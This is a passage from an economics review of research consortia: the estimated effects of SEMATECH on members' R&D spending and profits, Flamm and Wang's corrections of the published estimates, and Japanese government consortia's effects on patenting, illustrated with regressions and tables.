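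The missing members include IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, which built computers or telephone equipment as well as chips. They may have responded differently. A stock-market study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of such firms much more than that of specialist chip makers.

The simplest comparison uses average research intensity before and after 1988.

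| Research spending as a percentage of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5 | 11.4 | +0.9 |
| Non-members | 7.4 | 11.3 | +3.9 |

Research intensity rose by 0.9 percentage points among members and 3.9 among other firms, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 3 percentage points for members relative to non-members. This estimate measures SEMATECH's effect only if members would otherwise have matched the rise among non-members. Irwin and Klenow doubted this, because the mix of non-members was changing. New firms that entered in the mid-1980s may have spent more of their sales on research than the firms they replaced, which would raise the non-member average even if no existing firm changed its budget.

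Their regression deals with this through fixed effects for firms and years, to which it adds the firm's age group and its research intensity in the previous year:

*y*<sub>it</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub> + *b* × *Member*<sub>it</sub> + *h* × *y*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + age terms + *e*<sub>it</sub>

Here *y* is research intensity and *h* measures how much of one year's level carries over to the next. Irwin and Klenow ran the regression both unweighted, with every firm counting equally, and weighted by assets, so that Texas Instruments counts far more than a new company with one product. They also ran it with research spending divided by assets instead of sales.

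These are the article's published estimates of *b*, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Values within about two standard errors of an estimate are consistent with the data at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

| | 1970–1993, unweighted | 1970–1993, weighted | 1980–1993, unweighted | 1980–1993, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research / sales | −1.30 (0.49) | −1.02 (0.33) | −1.83 (0.60) | −1.84 (0.49) |
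| Research / assets | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) | −1.51 (0.49) | −1.20 (0.36) |

All eight estimates are negative, and seven are more than two standard errors from zero. Irwin and Klenow report that the results also held when they left out Intel or moved SEMATECH's starting date a year earlier or later.

Irwin and Klenow turned the estimates into dollars by taking a fall of 1.4 percentage points as typical. In 1991 the SEMATECH members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 per cent of sales. Without SEMATECH, they would have spent an estimated 12 per cent, or about $2.5 billion. The difference, 0.014 × $20.7 billion, is roughly $300 million, or about 9 per cent of the research spending of all the firms in the sample. This figure covers only the six members for which Irwin and Klenow had data, and it assumes that SEMATECH had no effect on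 sales or on other firms.

The assumption about sales matters because members' research intensity would also have fallen from 12 to 10.6 per cent if their research spending had not changed and their sales had been 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Sales might have risen this much for reasons unrelated to SEMATECH, for example if demand grew fastest for the chips that members made. The results for research spending divided by assets make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because assets respond more slowly to a boom. But a firm with growing sales usually builds factories, so its assets rise too.

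Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending, and five answered. Three said it had made no difference, meaning that they paid their dues out of an unchanged research budget. The other two said they spent less because their research had become more efficient. None of the five reported the increase that the commitment hypothesis predicts, though some of the nine that did not answer might have had one.

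### How much duplication the estimate implies

Under the sharing hypothesis, the fall in spending reveals *u*, the usefulness of SEMATECH's research to its members. Setting the fall that the effective-research equation predicts for SEMATECH, (28*u* − 1) per cent of sales, equal to 1.4 gives

*u* = 2.4 / 28 ≈ 0.09

A dollar of SEMATECH research would then have been worth about 9 cents of a member's own research. Because all 14 members received that research, together they could have cut about $1.20 of their own for each dollar SEMATECH spent.

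Most of the members' saving would still have come from the government. On these figures, each member cut its own research by 2.4 per cent of sales and paid 1 per cent in dues, a net saving of 1.4 per cent of sales. The government paid another 1 per cent, so firms and taxpayers together saved only 0.4 per cent.

However, the calculation uses dues that are too high for the firms in the sample. At a maximum of $15 million each, the six members paid at most $90 million together, or 0.43 per cent of their 1991 sales. The formula also implies much larger contributions than SEMATECH received. The six firms had average sales of $3.45 billion, and 14 firms of that size paying 1 per cent of sales each would have contributed $483 million a year before any matching grant, whereas SEMATECH's members actually contributed about $100 million.

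With the actual budget, the estimate implies far more duplication. For the six firms' total spending to fall by $290 million after they had paid dues of $90 million, they must have cut their own research by $380 million. SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, so if each firm found its work equally useful, then

6 × *u* × $200 million = $380 million

and *u* is about 0.32. If the other eight members benefited to the same degree, every dollar that SEMATECH spent would have replaced more than $4 of research in its members' laboratories.

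That is possible if many firms had been testing the same machines, but they would have had to duplicate a great deal of work in the areas SEMATECH worked on. A simpler explanation is that something else, such as faster growth in members' sales, caused part of the measured fall.

The lower dues also make commitment harder to detect. Under the commitment hypothesis, the six firms' spending could have risen by at most 0.43 per cent of sales. Most of the standard errors in Irwin and Klenow's table are about that large or larger, so Irwin and Klenow could have detected a big saving from sharing but had little chance of detecting a rise from commitment.

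### Profit, investment and productivity

If the sharing hypothesis is right, members' profits should also rise by the amount they save on research. Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH membership raised the return on sales by 5.4 to 6.7 percentage points relative to non-members (standard errors of 1.4 to 1.8). They considered their profit results broadly consistent with sharing.

But sharing can explain at most a modest part of the rise. At 1991 sales, the rise amounts to between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion a year, about four times the roughly $300 million saved on research. Statistical error is unlikely to account for the gap, since even the lowest of the four estimates, 5.44 points with a standard error of 1.38, has a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at about 2.7 points.

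New knowledge from SEMATECH might explain some of the rest, as the commitment hypothesis would predict. Irwin and Klenow list other developments around the same time, including a fall in the dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. If these developments helped the large members more than the small specialist firms in the comparison group, the difference would look like an effect of SEMATECH.

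Irwin and Klenow estimated a smaller rise, between 2.0 and 4.7 points, when they divided profit by assets instead of sales, and the lowest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results were much the same whichever year between 1987 and 1990 they used as the start, so timing didn't help to separate the hypotheses either.

They expected SEMATECH's work with equipment makers to encourage members to invest in more machines, since members got the improved models first. Investment fell from 17.1 to 15.6 per cent of sales at member firms, a smaller drop than the fall from 10.0 to 7.3 per cent at other firms. The regression estimate of SEMATECH's effect on investment was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

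Productivity should have been the best way to tell whether members had learned anything new, but the estimates are too imprecise to support the sharing hypothesis. Irwin and Klenow themselves call them uninformative. Members' labour productivity grew by 9.6 per cent a year before 1988 and 13.1 per cent afterwards, while growth among non-members fell from 9.2 to 8.9 per cent. But after adjustment for firm, year and age, the estimated effect of membership ranged from −0.4 to 5.8 percentage points a year, depending on the period and the weighting, with standard errors of 3.6 to 5.5. One of the middle estimates, a gain of 1.0 point, is compatible with anything from a loss of 6 points a year to a gain of 8.

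### Flamm and Wang's corrections

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and tried to reproduce the estimates. Many of their figures did not match the published ones, and they found two serious errors in the published results for research spending.

First, the article had swapped the columns for research divided by sales with those for research divided by assets. Irwin and Klenow's averages for members and non-members confirm this. They imply that research averaged 9.3 per cent of sales and 9.8 per cent of assets over the whole sample, but the columns labelled as sales give an average of 9.8 per cent.

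The swap alone would have mattered little, because the two sets of estimates are similar. The second error mattered more. The unweighted estimate for research divided by sales from 1970 to 1993 was reported as −1.04, but Flamm and Wang found that the regression had produced −0.01, which means that SEMATECH had no measurable effect. The weighted estimate of −1.53 was correct.

The dollar figure therefore depends on the weighting. The weighted estimate gives a saving of $317 million when applied to the members' 1991 sales, while the unweighted one gives $2 million. Weighting by assets makes sense for calculating total dollars, because large firms do most of the research. But it makes the answer depend on a few companies, and anything unusual that happened to those companies after 1988 will look like an effect of SEMATECH.

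Flamm and Wang then removed the firms that were poor comparisons, and used year-to-year changes and instrumental variables to correct the bias from including the previous year's research intensity. They also added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The table gives some of their estimates for research as a percentage of sales, again with standard errors in brackets. "Broad" firms make many kinds of integrated circuit, "narrow" firms make a few specialised kinds, and "fabless" firms design chips but do not make them.

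| Sample | Unweighted | Weighted by assets | Year-to-year changes with instruments, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms, to 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) | not given |
| Broad firms only, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) | −1.16 (2.00) |
| Broad and narrow firms, to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) | 0.05 (1.15) |
| Broad firms only, to 1998 | 1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) | −1.13 (1.58) |
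| Broad, narrow and fabless firms, to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) | −1.02 (2.60) |

The weighted estimates are negative in every sample and usually statistically significant. The unweighted estimates range from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, and none is statistically significant. The last column corrects the bias, but its standard errors are so large that the estimates are consistent with either a substantial fall or a substantial rise.

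These figures also cover only the first year's effect. If a firm carries over about a third of each year's change to the next, a fall of 1.5 points in the first year builds up to about 2.3 points. Flamm and Wang calculated these long-run effects and got a fall of around 2 per cent of sales from the original data, but in the extended data the weighted estimate for broad firms implied a fall of 8.7 per cent of sales. Members spent only about 11 per cent of sales on research after 1988, so a fall that large would mean they had cut their research budgets by more than 40 per cent. Such a cut is hard to believe, which suggests that the estimate reflects something other than SEMATECH.

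The standard errors were often larger in the extended sample, even though more data would normally make an estimate more precise. Flamm and Wang thought one reason might be that SEMATECH's effect had changed over time, so they estimated it separately for several periods. When they included both broad and narrow firms and weighted by assets, the first-year effect was a fall of 2.3 points for 1989 to 1992, 1.6 points for 1993 to 1997 and 5.5 points for 1998.

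The last of these is particularly odd, because the federal subsidy had already ended. Research spending rose sharply as a share of sales across the industry in 1998, and members did not keep up. Flamm and Wang suggest earlier joint research may have put members so far ahead that they could hold back while other firms spent heavily to catch up. They also suggest new foreign members may have brought extra money into the consortium. But the same gap would have appeared if non-members' sales had fallen faster than members' that year.

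Flamm and Wang conclude, with strong reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. Their evidence for a fall is stronger for the largest firms than for members in general. Their results do not establish the size of the fall, and the estimates that correct for bias cannot show that spending fell at all. Flamm had put the effect at approximately zero in an earlier version of the analysis, which he presented at the National Research Council symposium.

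Their re-analysis appears to be the most recent estimate of SEMATECH's effect on members' research budgets. Later studies have addressed other questions. *Government as Network Catalyst* and *Between Promise and Performance* (2019), for example, examine SEMATECH as a network of firms and the government's role in organising it.

### How members valued SEMATECH

Link, Teece and Finan (1996) asked member companies what they had gained from a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993 and calculated an internal rate of return. This is the annual rate at which the money spent would have had to grow to produce the reported benefits. If a member spent $1 million on a project and gained $1.5 million from it a year later, its rate of return would be 50 per cent.

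Such a calculation depends on the accuracy of the members' answers, and Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never tracked their benefits consistently. Some would not give a number, and the study counted their benefit as zero, so Link, Teece and Finan thought their result was probably too low. It could also be too high, because a sample of completed projects may leave out money spent on abandoned ones, and managers who had supported SEMATECH might have judged it generously. Link and Finan (1997) explain in a companion article, *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, that such studies were rare because companies and consortium managers thought they would be burdensome and lack rigour.

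A rate of return also does not show how members gained, because savings on duplicate tests and profits from new knowledge both count as benefits. The study did not measure the effect on members' own research or the benefit to society.

Members' accounts give some idea of where the benefits came from. According to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel believed it had saved between $200 million and $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. Under a pure sharing model, there would be no such savings, because members would have made the same improvements by themselves. Intel's estimate therefore fits better with SEMATECH having produced new knowledge, unless Intel would have found the same improvements alone. Executives from several members told the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress,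 that they had received useful technology and know-how. According to GAO's *SEMATECH* (1991), they singled out the programme that sent their own staff to work at the consortium.

SEMATECH later made much larger claims for itself. When it had been operating for almost 20 years, Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reported that one of its strategists said members earned a return of 540 per cent a year. SEMATECH depended on members' dues, so it had an interest in reporting a high return, and the article does not show how it calculated the figure.

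The members' payments are more convincing evidence than their estimates. When the federal subsidy ended, they kept funding SEMATECH and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain finding about SEMATECH, since many members must have thought it worth the cost. By the time they wrote, the consortium had become International SEMATECH, with 13 corporate members, 8 American and 5 foreign.

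This decision is also a rough test of the sharing hypothesis. Without a matching grant, a consortium of 13 equal members saves them money only if *u* is above 1/13, or about 0.077. At the standard formula's value of 0.09, members with dues of 1 per cent would have saved only about 0.1 per cent of sales, compared with 1.4 per cent while the government was paying half. They would have had little reason to stay and even less to increase their payments. Either SEMATECH's research was more useful than this value implies, or members gained something besides lower research costs.

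One such gain was coordination on the move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, which chip makers were preparing for in the late 1990s. The move required new machines throughout the factory. Moore explained that the whole industry had to move together because equipment makers could not afford to develop separate new generations of machines for both sizes. A SEMATECH member could help plan this change, which it could not have carried out alone however much it spent on research. Such a benefit need not change a member's research budget, so Irwin and Klenow's method could easily miss it.

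The renewal doesn't show that SEMATECH would have existed without public money. By 1996 the members had spent years learning what the consortium was good for, and the government had paid about half the cost of doing so. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the panel at the National Research Council symposium, thought it unlikely that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they could not risk being left out. The firms that renewed were also those that had found membership most useful. Three members had already left, and most American chip companies never joined.

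## Japanese consortia and their members' patents

Irwin and Klenow studied a single consortium, SEMATECH, and had data on only six of its members. Japanese ministries sponsored so many consortia that researchers can follow one firm through several of them and compare members with a large group of other firms. These researchers also count patents, so they can test whether members patented more as well as whether they spent more on R&D.

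### How the programmes worked

The government and the members shared the cost of each consortium. The best-known example was the VLSI project, which began in 1975 to help Japanese firms compete with American chip makers. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, puts its budget at 130 billion yen, of which the government paid 22 per cent. Japanese chip makers led the world after the project, and governments elsewhere set up similar consortia because they believed it had been a success.

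Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to collect data on every government-sponsored consortium formed between 1980 and 1992. Budgets averaged 9.6 billion yen in 1990 prices and ranged from 131 million to about 265 billion. Half the consortia lasted between four and eight years.

From the early 1980s, officials generally looked for members with complementary skills. Members often sold different products, and many projects aimed at markets where Japanese firms still did little business. The members therefore had less to lose from helping one another than SEMATECH's members, many of which made competing chips.

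Officials also wanted all members to receive all the results, though they did not always succeed. Members usually set up their own research groups to absorb what the consortium had learned. Firms told Branstetter and Sakakibara that when a technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel programme in-house so they could turn it into a product once the joint project ended. In such cases the consortium seems to have led to more research on the same subject, the opposite of what the sharing hypothesis predicts.

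Before 1990, the government directed that many, perhaps most, patents from joint research should belong to the consortium. A firm might therefore not own a discovery its staff made during the project. This makes it harder to measure a consortium's effect from its members' patents.

### The effect of joining one more consortium

In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) concluded that frequent participation raised members' research spending and the number of patents they obtained from a given amount of research. They used data from 1983 to 1989 on firms that took part in 195 projects. The projects started between the 1960s and 1992 and included 28 on semiconductors and computers, 25 on petroleum and chemicals, and 25 on food and drink, so the results are not limited to electronics.

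Branstetter and Sakakibara counted how many consortia each firm belonged to in each year. Their main regression has the form

log(*P*<sub>it</sub>) = *k* + *g* × log(*R*<sub>it</sub>) + *b* × *M*<sub>it</sub> + other terms + *e*<sub>it</sub>

where *P* is the number of US patents that firm *i* applied for in year *t* and later received, *R* is its research spending and *M* is the number of consortia it belonged to. The other terms allow for the firm's capital, its industry and the year. If *b* is 0.023, a firm obtains about 2.3 per cent more patents from the same research spending when it belongs to one more consortium. A second regression puts research spending on the left-hand side and tests whether it rises with *M*.

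Officials may have chosen firms that were already good at research, so Branstetter and Sakakibara used several methods to estimate the effect of membership. A random-effects regression compares firms with one another as well as with their own past, and it assumes that lasting differences between firms are unrelated to membership. A fixed-effects regression avoids that assumption by comparing each firm only with its own past.

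They also used a firm's earlier memberships as an instrument for its current ones. *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia on Research Productivity* (Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2002) explains that if ministries keep inviting the same firms, whatever the current quality of their research, past membership affects current membership and affects patents only through it.

The table gives the Branstetter and Sakakibara estimates that allow for differences between years. Each estimate is the percentage change from one more consortium, with its standard error in brackets.

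| | Random effects | Fixed effects | Earlier memberships as instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 1.4 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.7) | not given |
| US patents from the same research spending | 2.9 (1.0) | 2.3 (1.2) | 5.0 (1.1) |

Earlier memberships predict current ones extremely well, with a correlation of 0.91 between the number of consortia a firm belonged to in one year and the number three years before. But a firm that officials chose in 1981 because it had an excellent laboratory probably still had one in 1987. Its past memberships would then be a sign of good research, which raises patents with or without a consortium. This may be why using past memberships as an instrument gives an estimated gain about twice as large as fixed effects do.

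The fixed-effects estimate for patents is more conservative and just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The result for research spending is weaker still. Firms in more consortia spent more on research than other firms of the same size, but a firm's own spending barely changed when it belonged to one more consortium. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 1.3 per cent to a rise of 1.5 per cent.

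Most of the argument about duplication depends on this spending result. If members only shared research, patents per yen would rise only because members spent less on the same number of patents. If spending and patents per yen both rise, members must be producing more patents in total, so they are doing research, or learning things, that they otherwise would not.

If the gain in patents is real, even unchanged spending is hard to reconcile with pure sharing. For the total number of patents to stay the same, a firm would have to cut its research enough to offset a gain of 2.3 per cent in patents per unit of research. In the fixed-effects regression, a firm that spends 1 per cent less on research gets only 0.27 per cent fewer patents, so it would have to cut its spending by about 8 per cent for each additional consortium, which is far outside the confidence interval.

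Members may still have avoided some duplication and spent the savings on new projects. The subsidy may also have helped, because government money left out of a firm's reported research spending would make its research look more productive. The fixed-effects estimate for patents is also imprecise, so the true gain could be close to zero, in which case spending would not need to have fallen.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also looked for direct evidence that members learned more from other companies. They measured how much research other firms were doing in technologies close to each firm's own. In the random-effects regression, a 1 per cent increase in this outside research was associated with 0.4 per cent more patents at most firms and 1.1 per cent more at frequent participants. With fixed effects, the difference between the two groups shrank from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points, with a standard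 error of 0.3. Frequent participants may simply have always been good at using other firms' ideas.

### Patents over the life of a consortium

Firms' memberships changed so slowly that the 1998 study provided little evidence about when the gains arrived. In 2002, Branstetter and Sakakibara instead measured time from the start of each consortium. Using data on about 145 consortia, they counted each firm's Japanese patent applications in the technologies that a consortium targeted. They compared members with other research-intensive Japanese firms and controlled for project funding, money from overlapping consortia, and the firm's average patenting in the five years before the project.

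The regression contains one set of year terms for all firms and another for members alone. If a ministry launches a consortium in a field where patenting is about to rise sharply, the first set captures the increase that members and non-members share. Members' lead over non-members is measured by the second set, whose coefficients are logarithms. The coefficient of 0.488 for the starting year therefore means that members filed 63 per cent more patents than comparable firms (*e*<sup>0.488</sup> = 1.63).

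| Years since the start | Coefficient for members | Members' patents compared with non-members' | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.488 | 63% more | 42% to 87% more |
| 3 | 0.375 | 45% more | 27% to 67% more |
| 5 | 0.554 | 74% more | 51% to 101% more |
| 8 | 0.132 | 14% more | 3% fewer to 34% more |
| 9 | 0.623 | 86% more | 47% to 136% more |
| 12 | 1.04 | 183% more | 101% to 298% more |

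Members seem to start well ahead, lose most of their lead by the eighth year and then pull much further ahead than before. But the later figures come from fewer consortia because the data end in 1994. Only consortia that started by 1982, for example, can be observed in their twelfth year. Part of the change between years may therefore come from comparing different consortia.

### Why members were ahead from the start

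Joint research could hardly have led to 63 per cent more patents in the year it began, because the members had to hire or assign staff, run experiments and write up the results before they could apply for patents.

Most of the gap in the starting year therefore probably existed before the consortium did. The regression adjusts for earlier patenting with a five-year average, which understates the current level of a firm whose patenting is growing. For example, a future member's patent applications might rise by 19 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to the consortium, while other firms' applications stay constant. In the starting year, the member would be 63 per cent above its five-year average and the others would be at theirs. The regression would then show the gap that Branstetter and Sakakibara found, even if the consortium had no effect.

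Other explanations are possible. A firm might file patents on its existing ideas just before it starts working with other companies, to make clear who owns them. It might also begin its parallel in-house programme while the consortium is still being planned. In both cases the consortium would affect patents immediately, but the early filings would be weak evidence of what members learned from one another.

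Branstetter and Sakakibara argue that if patenting rises in the targeted fields at precisely the time of the project, the consortium is likely to be at least part of the reason. This would be more convincing if members' lead had grown during the project. Their lead was smaller than in the starting year in six of the next eight years, somewhat larger in the other two, and clearly larger only from the ninth year. If the initial gap of 63 per cent was unrelated to the consortium and would have lasted, the remaining gain in year 12 is about 74 per cent.

 

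American data raise a similar doubt. Sakakibara and Branstetter applied the method from their 1998 paper to the Advanced Technology Program, through which the US government funded 96 consortia between 1990 and 1995. In their fixed-effects estimates, a firm obtained nearly 8 per cent more patents from the same research spending for each consortium it belonged to. The average participant had about 132 patents a year, so one consortium would add roughly ten a year.

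Almost none of these projects had finished when the data ended in 1995. Sakakibara and Branstetter conclude that their estimate is probably too low, because the Japanese gains came late. But such a large early gain could also mean that firms joined when their research was already going well.

### The stricter estimate of about 5 per cent

Adding fixed effects reduced the gain in US patents to about 5 per cent. It also left too little information to estimate a separate effect for each year, so Branstetter and Sakakibara used one term for the years when the project was running and a smooth curve for the change over time.

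The switch from Japanese to US patents is unlikely to explain why the gain is so much smaller, since they report that US patents gave a similar year-by-year pattern without the fixed effects. Most of the apparent advantage in the table therefore seems to come from differences between the firms. The 5 per cent estimate could still be too high if members' patenting was already growing faster, because a fixed effect does not remove differences in growth. It could be too low if patents on members' inventions belonged to the consortium.

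The 5 per cent rise also applies only to patents in the technologies that a consortium targeted. If these make up a tenth of a firm's patents, its total rises by 0.5 per cent. The 1998 fixed-effects estimate was a 2.3 per cent rise in all of a firm's patents. Both estimates can be right only if consortia also raised members' patenting in other fields, or if the targeted fields made up nearly half of their patents.

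### The dip and the patent-assignment rule

Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members' lead shrank and then recovered because of the rule that gave patents to the consortium. A member that made a useful discovery in the sixth year of a seven-year project had a reason to keep it quiet and apply for the patent itself after the project ended. The lead fell around the time most consortia were ending and rose soon afterwards, as this explanation predicts.

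Another explanation they offer is that, after a project ended, members may have used what they had learned to do much more research on the subject in their own laboratories. The late patents would then come from new work that the consortium made worthwhile, as the complementarity explanation predicts. Under the first explanation, members had made the discoveries earlier and only delayed applying for patents.

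The year terms for all firms suggest that neither explanation is complete. Adding the two sets of coefficients gives members' own patenting, which was almost the same in year 8 as in year 5. Non-members' patenting rose by 51 per cent over those three years, which closed the gap. Between years 8 and 9, members' patenting rose by 15 per cent and non-members' fell by 30 per cent, so most of the recovery also came from the change in non-members' patenting.

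Members might have shared in the earlier rise if they had not been holding back patent applications. But a rule about who owns a consortium's patents cannot easily explain why firms outside it suddenly applied for fewer patents. At least part of the jump more likely comes from the change in which consortia the data cover.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also ran a regression that added the consortium's own patents to its members'. If the dip had occurred only because patents were registered in the consortium's name, it should have disappeared from the combined count. The combined count still fell by about 12 per cent between years 5 and 7 before recovering. That fits a delay in filing better than a change in who held the patents, though the fall is small compared with the margin of error.

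Consortia that started after the rule changed would provide a better test. If delay caused the dip, it should not appear among their members. But a consortium that began in 1990 had reached only its fourth year when the data ended.

### Sharing costs or learning skills

Members' reasons for joining could help show which explanation is right. Firms that mainly want to share costs should welcome the chance to spend less, while firms that want to learn from partners may need to spend more. In Sakakibara's survey of research managers, which covered 86 projects that had ended or were nearly complete in 1992, the managers emphasized training researchers, which suggests learning mattered to them.

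In her 1999 study, Sakakibara examined what the two motives imply for research budgets. Economic models had mostly treated consortia as a way to share fixed costs, work at a larger scale and avoid duplication. These benefits do not require the members to know different things. Her own model has two firms with different expertise, and each needs to do research to understand the other's results. The first firm's effective research is then

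*E*<sub>1</sub> = *R*<sub>1</sub> + *v* × *w* × *R*<sub>2</sub>

where *w* is the share of its knowledge that the second firm passes on, and *v* is the fraction of this that the first firm can absorb. A firm raises *v* by doing more research itself.

Suppose that the partner spends 100 on research and passes on half of what it learns, and that the first firm can absorb 40 per cent of that. The first firm gains 20 in effective research. If it spends another 10 on its own laboratory and can then absorb 50 per cent, it gains 25 from the partner. The extra 10 therefore adds 15 to its effective research, 10 directly and 5 through better absorption, so the consortium has made the firm's own research more worthwhile.

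In Sakakibara's numerical example, an index from 0 to 1 measures how much the firms' expertise differs. A consortium lowers production costs when the index is above 0.75, but raises research spending only when it is above 0.9. Between these values, members spend less on research and still have lower production costs than they would without the consortium. The model assumes that the firms' research never overlaps, so the saving in research spending does not come from avoiding duplication.

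Sakakibara tested whether the diversity of a consortium's members affects their research spending, using data on 267 Japanese firms and 73 consortia over 13 years. She measured diversity using members' main industries and patents, and controlled for each firm's usual spending, sales and subsidy. Firms spent more on research after joining consortia with diverse members, while firms in consortia whose members had similar capabilities were more likely to cut their spending.

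This could explain why the average effect on spending in the 1998 study was close to zero with fixed effects, since rises in some consortia would offset falls in others. It also suggests that sharing affected spending in some consortia and complementarity in others. However, a firm may join a diverse consortium because it has already decided to enter a new field, in which case it would have spent more on research anyway. More spending also need not mean more patents, and Branstetter and Sakakibara found better patent results in consortia whose members had similar technology.

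### Robot consortia and the quality of patents

Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura (2008) studied 12 Japanese robot consortia in *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity*. They tried to allow for differences in the value of patents by counting the claims in each firm's patents. Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent protects, and a patent with more claims usually covers more.

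Lechevalier and colleagues' data cover 316 firms and 13,711 patents from 1991 to 2004. Only 36 of the firms had taken part in a consortium, and official reports linked only 94 of the patents directly to the projects. Some robot makers seemed reluctant to join, probably because they did not want to disclose information. Toyota and Sony joined none of the 17 government robot programmes that the researchers reviewed, while Hitachi and Toshiba each joined seven.

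Lechevalier and colleagues estimate a coefficient of 0.1547, which implies that an additional past consortium raised a firm's number of patent claims by 17 per cent. They report the effect as 2.3 per cent because they multiplied the 17 per cent by 0.14, the average number of past consortia per firm in the sample. The smaller figure is the average gain across all firms, most of which had never joined a consortium, so it understates the effect of joining one more. The estimate allows for lasting differences between firms and uses the number of inventors as a proxy for research spending.

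A rise of 17 per cent is large, and part of it may reflect selection. When Lechevalier and colleagues used memberships from three to five years earlier as instruments, each consortium appeared to add 22.5 claims a year, although the average firm had only 32. When they used memberships from six to eight years earlier, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The outcome is a firm's total number of claims, which rises even if the firm only files more patents of the same quality.

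Lechevalier and colleagues also counted how often later patents cited a firm's patents, a more direct sign that other inventors found them useful. They found no effect of consortia on citations, but their citation data stopped in 1997, and the effect on claims became clear only from 1998.

In that year, the government launched a project on humanoid robots, its first with a strategy for the whole industry. Earlier projects had narrow aims, such as a robot to deliver meals to elderly people. Lechevalier and colleagues think the better design explains the improvement. The humanoid project met some of its technical goals but led to no commercial products. Its members included Honda, the leading firm in the field, so patent claims could have risen because stronger firms were joining at a time when their robot research was already expanding.

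The researchers also compared government consortia with private cooperation, which they identified from patents whose inventors worked for different organisations. Past work in government consortia was associated with more patent claims, but past private cooperation was not. Companies told them that negotiating who would own the results was troublesome, and that cooperation was easier when the government or a large firm led it. The association with government consortia disappeared when the researchers looked only at firms that had joined at least one, so it may reflect which firms took part.

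## Which consortia raise patenting most

In the second half of their 2002 article, Branstetter and Sakakibara looked for features shared by the Japanese consortia whose members patented most, since the average gain of about 5 per cent could have come from a few consortia or from all of them. They tested Katz's two predictions, that consortia do better when members can learn a lot from one another and worse when they compete for the same customers. They also examined whether basic research, central organisation and budgets made a difference.

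### Comparing one firm in several consortia

If consortia of chip makers produce more patents than consortia of food companies, the chip consortia may be better designed, or chip makers may patent more whatever they join. Branstetter and Sakakibara could partly separate these explanations because many Japanese firms joined several consortia. They gave each firm a fixed effect, so their estimates compare how the same firm did in different kinds of consortia.

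For example, a firm's patents in the targeted field might rise by 40 per cent after it joins a consortium of companies with similar technology, but by only 20 per cent after it joins one whose members work on very different technology. The firm's general skill at research cannot explain the gap, because it is the same firm both times.

In its simplest form the regression is

log(*P*<sub>after</sub>) − log(*P*<sub>before</sub>) = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b* × *T*<sub>j</sub> + *c* × *M*<sub>j</sub> + other terms + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

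where *P*<sub>after</sub> is the number of patents that firm *i* obtains in the fields targeted by consortium *j*, over as much of the first 15 years as the data cover. *P*<sub>before</sub> is its total from the years before the project. *T* is the technological proximity of the members and *M* is their product-market proximity. The other terms include the consortium's budget and the firm's total research spending.

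The coefficients *b* and *c* compare consortia only with one another, so they do not show whether any consortium did better than none. The fixed effect also does not control for differences in how seriously a firm takes each project. A firm may send its best researchers to one consortium and join another mainly to please the ministry.

### How to measure similarity and rivalry

Technological proximity compares the mix of patents that two firms hold:

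*T* = (sum of *A*<sub>k</sub> × *B*<sub>k</sub>) / √[(sum of *A*<sub>k</sub>²) × (sum of *B*<sub>k</sub>²)]

where *A*<sub>k</sub> and *B*<sub>k</sub> are the two firms' patents in field *k*. Suppose firm A has 30 patents in lasers and 40 in sensors, while firm B has 40 in sensors and 30 in batteries. They overlap only in sensors, so the top of the fraction is 40 × 40 = 1,600. Each firm's squared patent counts add up to 2,500, so the bottom is also 2,500, and *T* is 0.64. If firm B had ten times as many patents in each field, *T* would still be 0.64. The figure for a consortium is the average over all pairs of members, and the mean across the Japanese consortia was 0.47.

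Product-market proximity is the share of a firm's product markets in which it meets another member. If firm A sells in 4 markets, firm B sells in 20, and they meet in 2, then A's proximity to B is 0.5 but B's proximity to A is only 0.1. The difference makes sense because B is a more serious rival to A than A is to B. In a consortium of these two firms, the average proximity would be 0.3. Branstetter and Sakakibara calculated this average from market-share data on 591 narrowly defined markets, and the mean was 0.17.

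This measure of rivalry is fairly crude. It counts a market that brings in 1 per cent of a firm's sales the same as one that brings in 60 per cent, and the data cover only the leading firms in each market.

### Similar technology, different customers

The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. In the first column each consortium is a single observation, so there are no firm fixed effects.

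| | Whole consortia, Japanese patents | Firm fixed effects, Japanese patents | Firm fixed effects, US patents | Firm and consortium fixed effects, US patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological proximity | 0.950 (0.260) | 0.471 (0.188) | 0.636 (0.110) | 1.087 (0.317) |
| Product-market proximity | −0.625 (0.315) | −0.216 (0.270) | −0.474 (0.162) | −0.464 (0.318) |

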